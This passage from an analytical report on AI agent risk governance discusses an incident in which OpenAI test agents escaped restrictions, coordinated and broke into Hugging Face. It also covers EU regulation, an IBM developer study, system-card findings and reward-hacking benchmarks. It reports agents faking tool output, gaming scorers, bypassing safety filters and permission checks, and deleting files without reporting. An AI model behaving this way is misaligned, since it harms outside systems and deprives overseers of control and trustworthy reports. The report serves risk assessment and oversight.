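| Use shows that a known risk is higher than people thought | Agents reach the internet despite the restrictions | Late May |
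| A new model arrives | Agents running the new research model take part in the takeover of the package service | 26 June |
| Evidence materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | Responders find agents on separate tasks exchanging messages | 27 June |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs | Responders find the administrator-level takeover | 5 July |
| Another organisation suffers a serious incident involving a similar model | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent | 16 July |

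It's debatable whether the EU code required OpenAI to apply its triggers to a research prototype, but the triggers were public and easy to copy. Three of the five rows fall before the restart, not counting the arrival of the new model, whose exact date OpenAI hasn't given.

The break-in itself was a sixth trigger. Safety experts took it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Evidence like this should reopen the decision to accept the risk of every system built on similar models, including systems not involved in the incident.

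### What the outside investigators could examine

Almost everything the public knows about these decisions comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's side of the response. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* makes the same complaint about the incident as a whole.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. According to a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, the work was originally planned to take two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to look at more data.

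Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common aim in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept a cheat. Agents had a general method of cheating within four hours, so a weekly risk meeting would have been far too slow to catch this.

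The investigators also found faked tool output in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those they examined. Most of the fakes were obvious trials, and few seemed intended to deceive people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the faked output unless OpenAI means only attempts to edit the logs afterwards, a distinction that matters to anyone who plans to rely on monitors.

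The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded whether the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators took no payment and didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. Their work is good evidence about the agents, but there is no independent finding on whether the on-call staff or the people behind the restart judged the risk sensibly.

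### The changes OpenAI announced

The most relevant change reverses the burden of proof. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They must therefore pause if they confirm such an alert, whereas on 27 June responders confirmed that the activity was real and then found a reason to tolerate it.

This works only if the alert counts as severe, and OpenAI was still developing its severity levels in August. Its list of warning signs includes attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, so a repeat of what happened on 27 June ought to qualify. The company is also working on software that stops a run if nobody answers the alert.

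OpenAI has promised to clarify who can stop a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The promise suggests that some of this was unclear in July. It doesn't yet include a written statement of the residual risk at each restart, which would be easy to add.

OpenAI now monitors written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, use tools. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to tune the system to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the same incident is an easy test. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misconduct in one record is different from raising a usable alarm across millions.

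The company also stopped all work with the research model, paused some training and, as of late August, was holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of safety. These steps show that a company can withdraw its acceptance of a risk, but they were much more disruptive than a one-day pause in June would have been.

### Anthropic's search

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to reconsider its own cyber testing. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic suspended all its cyber tests and began searching its past runs, according to an unsigned news summary, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The search found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had got into outside systems. The earliest incident was in April. The search later contributed to Anthropic's higher rating of misalignment risk.

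Anthropic stopped first and investigated afterwards, the reverse of what OpenAI had done on 27 June. Anthropic had a much stronger warning, so the comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's on-call staff. Its response does show that another company's incident can be a practical trigger for a review. Any organisation that tests agents could have checked in July whether the same thing had happened to it, and Anthropic found that it had been running the risk for about three months without knowing.

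### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers two days later and first used them to demand information from more than 30 AI companies. According to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office reportedly found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

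In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. A company can answer the last question convincingly only if it kept dated versions of its risk assessment. Without them, it would have to reconstruct what it believed in June, and it would have an incentive to overstate how careful it had been.

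Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the Commission's position that it has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic.

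### Does the research exemption apply?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that a company hasn't yet placed on the market or put into service, but it doesn't exempt testing in the real world. OpenAI's agents were in a laboratory test that accidentally became a real attack, which lawmakers don't seem to have anticipated.

Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, which gives that view some support. Greenblatt's summary attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. But DIGITAL SME points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product in Europe, and that its provider has duties to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with reduced safeguards that no customer could use. It is far from obvious whether that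 version counts as a different model for legal purposes.

The Commission also told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, responded that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He thought lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption did cover models that escape from tests.

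A third argument concerns what OpenAI did before the escape. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This fits the history better than an argument about where the laboratory ends, because it takes into account the restart on 7 July and what OpenAI's staff already knew. The exemption's wording is still an obstacle, because it covers research and testing as such.

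The exemption ought to protect experiments that stay inside the laboratory, since their risks fall mainly on the company running them. Once a company has seen its agents get out, as OpenAI had by late May, that reason is much weaker. OpenAI has also signed the code of practice, whose rule on accepting risk covers development and internal use. If the code covers the research model, the Commission could ask OpenAI for its reasons for the restart without waiting for a court to rule on the exemption. If it doesn't, a company can keep its most dangerous prototypes outside the code by never releasing them.

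## What product teams record and publish about their agents

OpenAI published a detailed account of its decisions because something had gone wrong. Ordinary product teams make smaller decisions of the same kind, but outsiders seldom learn how they make them. In *The Perils of Agency*, a June 2026 study, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM asked people who build agents which risks they worry about and what they do about them.

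### What 35 developers worried about

The researchers interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. All had worked on reducing the risks of a user-facing IBM agent. Each developer ranked five risks they had already marked as relevant to their product, then drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk their team had tried to reduce. The unwanted event goes in the middle, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the controls in between. For the accounts agent, the event might be a payment to an attacker. A filter on invoices would go on the causes side, and a daily payment cap on the consequences side.

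Inaccuracy was the most common worry (19 of the 35 developers), followed by actions that nobody could explain or trace (16) and leaks of confidential or personal information (14). Ten developers worried that the tools and data connected to their agent could be attacked or damaged. A cybersecurity team had caught one IT agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on the system. Eight developers worried about agents breaking the rules set for them. Teams typically wrote these rules into the agent's prompt, and one developer said such constraints "are not really constraints". The counts include only developers who raised a topic, so others may have shared a worry without mentioning it.

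The developers said much less about harms further from the product, such as lost jobs and users' privacy. Fourteen people did mention leaks, but they were mainly thinking of company repositories and customer data. They said little about how much personal information an agent needs to work at all.

### Ranking by business success

When the developers ranked their risks, they mostly considered what each would do to the product. Fourteen considered whether a risk would spoil the agent's work, 13 whether it would put users off, and 12 how bad a failure would be once the agent was live. A severity column completed this way measures harm to the business. If the recruitment agent's team did the same, unfairly rejecting applicants would count only if it led to a fine, a lost client or bad publicity. Eleven developers also considered legal compliance, including with the EU's AI Act, so harm to outsiders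 can affect the ranking through regulation.

The developers also tended to give a risk higher priority if nobody knew a good way to reduce it, which is sensible because more of that risk will probably remain. They gave lower priority to risks that they trusted their model or tools to prevent. One developer worried less about an agent inventing tool calls because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". These priorities already included the effect of a control, which is the same flaw as in the score in Singapore's worked example.

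Responsibility for risks was often unclear. Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks that came from another team's component or seemed to be outside their job. One team's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw, but the people who built the tool didn't prioritize fixing it. Another developer said there was "no one ready to take the responsibility". The study has plenty of evidence about who was expected to fix a risk, but very little about who had the authority to accept one.

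### Controls that teams couldn't measure

To test a control, a team needs ground truth, meaning a trusted record of what the right result would have been. Ten of the 35 developers had trouble assessing risk, often because they had no such record. One was building a legal and compliance agent and saw almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Another couldn't get enough examples from a client to test a specialised agent. Teams like these may have nothing to enter in the evidence column of a risk register, even if they are conscientious.

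Teams can test for some errors without knowing the right answer. The matched pairs in the recruitment register do this, because both applications in a pair should get the same score. The legal team could similarly swap the names of the parties in a contract and count how often the agent's answer changed. Human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting when agents cheat, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants a detectable shortcut in each task and uses software to check whether the agent took it. Such tests find only the errors they are designed to find, so a legal agent that gave the same wrong answer to both versions of the contract would pass.

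The study also found that many controls were themselves agents or language models. Fourteen developers checked their agents' actions, for example with a second agent that reviewed the first one's output. Seventeen worried that controls were inconsistent, and one called such a check "another point of failure". The second model may make the same mistakes as the first, as in the earlier example of two filters that missed the same CVs. Because the team lacks ground truth, it can't measure the checker's accuracy either.

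Suppose the accounts agent gets 5% of its 10,000 monthly tasks wrong, and a checking agent catches 80% of the mistakes but also rejects 4% of the correct work. (These figures are invented.) The checker flags 400 real mistakes and 380 correct results, and misses 100 mistakes. A team that treated every flag as a mistake would record an error rate of 7.8% instead of 5%. It would also have no figure for the 100 missed mistakes, which are the residual risk. A person could estimate that number by checking a random 500 of the 9,220 results that the checker passed, which should turn up about five mistakes.

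The researchers suggest that design documents state whether each control is itself agentic. A risk register could record this in an extra column, showing which controls might be vulnerable to the same planted text.

### What a limit costs

The most common way to limit an agent, used by 15 developers, was to make it less adaptable, for example by fixing its steps or the form of its answers. Eight restricted its tools or how it could use them, and seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions. One team had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries and found that results became harder to repeat. The team now runs the agent as a predefined workflow.

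Twelve developers described a direct trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent becomes. The researchers consider this the central tension in the field: companies make products more agentic, then make them less agentic to reduce the resulting risks.

Limits can make an agent less useful, but some do so much less than others. Letting users undo an agent's actions takes almost nothing away from them. One developer let its agent use a confidential sales database and web search, but never together, which blocks one route for leaks while keeping both tools. Another let users check long tasks partway through, so they no longer had to wait an hour to discover that the agent had gone wrong. This probably made the agent more useful as well as safer. Teams should probably try limits like these before removing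 a whole capability, although two developers pointed out that some actions can't be undone.

All 35 developers worked for one large company with its own AI ethics board, and the researchers chose people who had already dealt with agent risks. Typical teams may well be less aware of these risks. The researchers also relied on what the developers told them and didn't audit the teams' registers, so the study is better evidence of what the teams knew than of what they wrote down.

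### What reaches the public

The AI Agent Index examines the same problem from outside the product teams. Its latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 prominent agents, including chat, browser and workflow products. It draws on public information and email correspondence with developers to fill in 45 fields about each agent. It found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and most of the gaps concerned safety or how agents interact with other systems and websites.

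The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, covering matters such as autonomy and real-world risks. Developers disclosed internal safety results for five agents, and the Index found third-party testing for seven, while nine had published capability scores.

A blank field can mean the developer never ran a test, or that it ran one and kept the result private. The IBM interviews make the second explanation plausible, since teams there had performance thresholds, access rules and checking agents that an outsider might never hear about. The Index's statement that 23 agents "have no third-party testing" is a little too strong, because a company could have hired a tester under a confidentiality agreement and ignored the researchers' email.

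The Index can also make a company look better than it is. A published system card proves that somebody wrote a public document, but the team may have decided to launch before anyone read it. Public documents also cannot show whether an internal register names the person who accepted a risk or records refused launches. For a customer, though, an unpublished test is almost as unhelpful as no test, because neither gives the customer a number to enter in its own register.

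### A system card read as a risk record

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has a chapter on agents. It covers misuse of coding and computer-use agents, agents that run influence campaigns, and prompt injection, which Anthropic tests in coding, computer use and web browsing.

Some of the most relevant entries for the accounts agent are in the chapter on alignment, so a team that read only the chapter on agents would miss them. While monitoring its own use of the model, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. All this occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, but if the accounts agent behaved the same way and produced 200,000 outputs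 a month, that could still mean up to 20 cases a month. The model also accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did, which matters for an agent that pays invoices.

The chapter also mixes results measured with and without controls. Anthropic tested malicious use without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, but its prompt injection tests included a safeguard that can pass a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone copying the results into a risk register would need to put the two kinds in separate columns.

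For prompt injection, Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview makes the comparison directly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, part of a set of notes on that card, gives the share of tests in which an attack on a browser agent succeeded:

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.7% (1 of 148) | 0% |

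A register needs both columns, because the second alone would hide how much a gap in the safeguards matters for each model. With Opus 4.6, nearly all the protection comes from the safeguards, so a gap in their coverage, like the one in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, would be serious. Such a gap would make hardly any difference with Mythos Preview.

Attack success rates have fallen further since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. Even if real attacks resembled those scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. OpenAI has admitted that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

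An attack success rate also depends on how many attempts it covers. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. If the attempts were independent, the rate for a single attempt would be about 0.13%. The accounts agent receives 100 malicious texts a month, so a team that took 2.0% as the rate per text would expect two successful attacks a month instead of one every seven or eight months. The fallback in Fable 5.1 also has a drawback, because the model that takes over, Opus 4.8, was more vulnerable in the same test. Attackers succeeded against it 5.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% against Fable 5.

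### Is acceptance argued or implied?

Anthropic argues for accepting some of these risks and only implies that it accepts others. In the Fable 5.1 card, it rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low and refers to its company-wide risk report for the argument. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) briefly justifies a later release despite the risk of misuse in biology and cyber-attacks. Fable's safeguards in those areas allow the company to offer it to everyone, while only approved organisations get Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards.

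The Fable 5.1 card's summary describes the model as Anthropic's most robust yet against prompt injection on an outside benchmark. It doesn't state what rate of successful attacks would have stopped the release, so readers have to infer from the launch that the company found the remaining risk acceptable.

Comparison with earlier models is a weak acceptance criterion, because small declines can add up. If each of five releases were 10% worse than the one before, and Anthropic judged each "comparable", the last would be 61% worse than the starting point. This hasn't been a problem for prompt injection, where results have tended to improve. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and the company released it. The release may have been justified, since those tests again left out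 the production safeguards. However, the card doesn't explain why the result was acceptable, as a risk record would.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, sees a similar problem with Anthropic's explicit thresholds. He complains that the scores rise with each model and Anthropic then decides whether they cross a line, and he wants to know what result would have triggered the next biological threshold. He still thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

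### Public rates from an outside tester

Most public data on AI model safety come from the developers' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, is an alternative with 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

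Gray Swan's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Where a developer might have entered "medium" in a risk register a year ago, they can now cite one of these figures with its date and source.

However, the average can hide large differences between scenarios. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. If that scenario resembled the developer's product, 20% would be the better estimate. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which is sensible but makes it harder for a developer to judge how closely a scenario resembles the product.

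Rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts at a set of hacking tasks, whereas earlier audits had reported 0.3% and 3.4%. Part of the gap arises because the 0.3% was a share of all logs, including failures. The strictest warnings against cheating cut its frequency from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. A product team's prompt could therefore greatly raise or lower a published rate.

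The score also doesn't measure severity, because an agent that deletes a colleague's file and one that takes a harmless shortcut both count as one cheating run. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier rated 79% negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified these complaints, and people are probably more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance. The collection also doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Multiplying Gray Swan's rate by this 3.4% would therefore not give a reliable estimate of how often severe cheating occurs.

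*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August that offers some support for this view, in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways. The tracker's cheating rate doesn't measure that connection, so developers shouldn't cite the rate as the probability of a catastrophe.

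The differences between models are probably more reliable than the rates. A team choosing between models that score 4% and 63% has a good reason to prefer the first. The team would have to test its own accounts agent with planted unmatched invoices to find out how often it marks them as matched.
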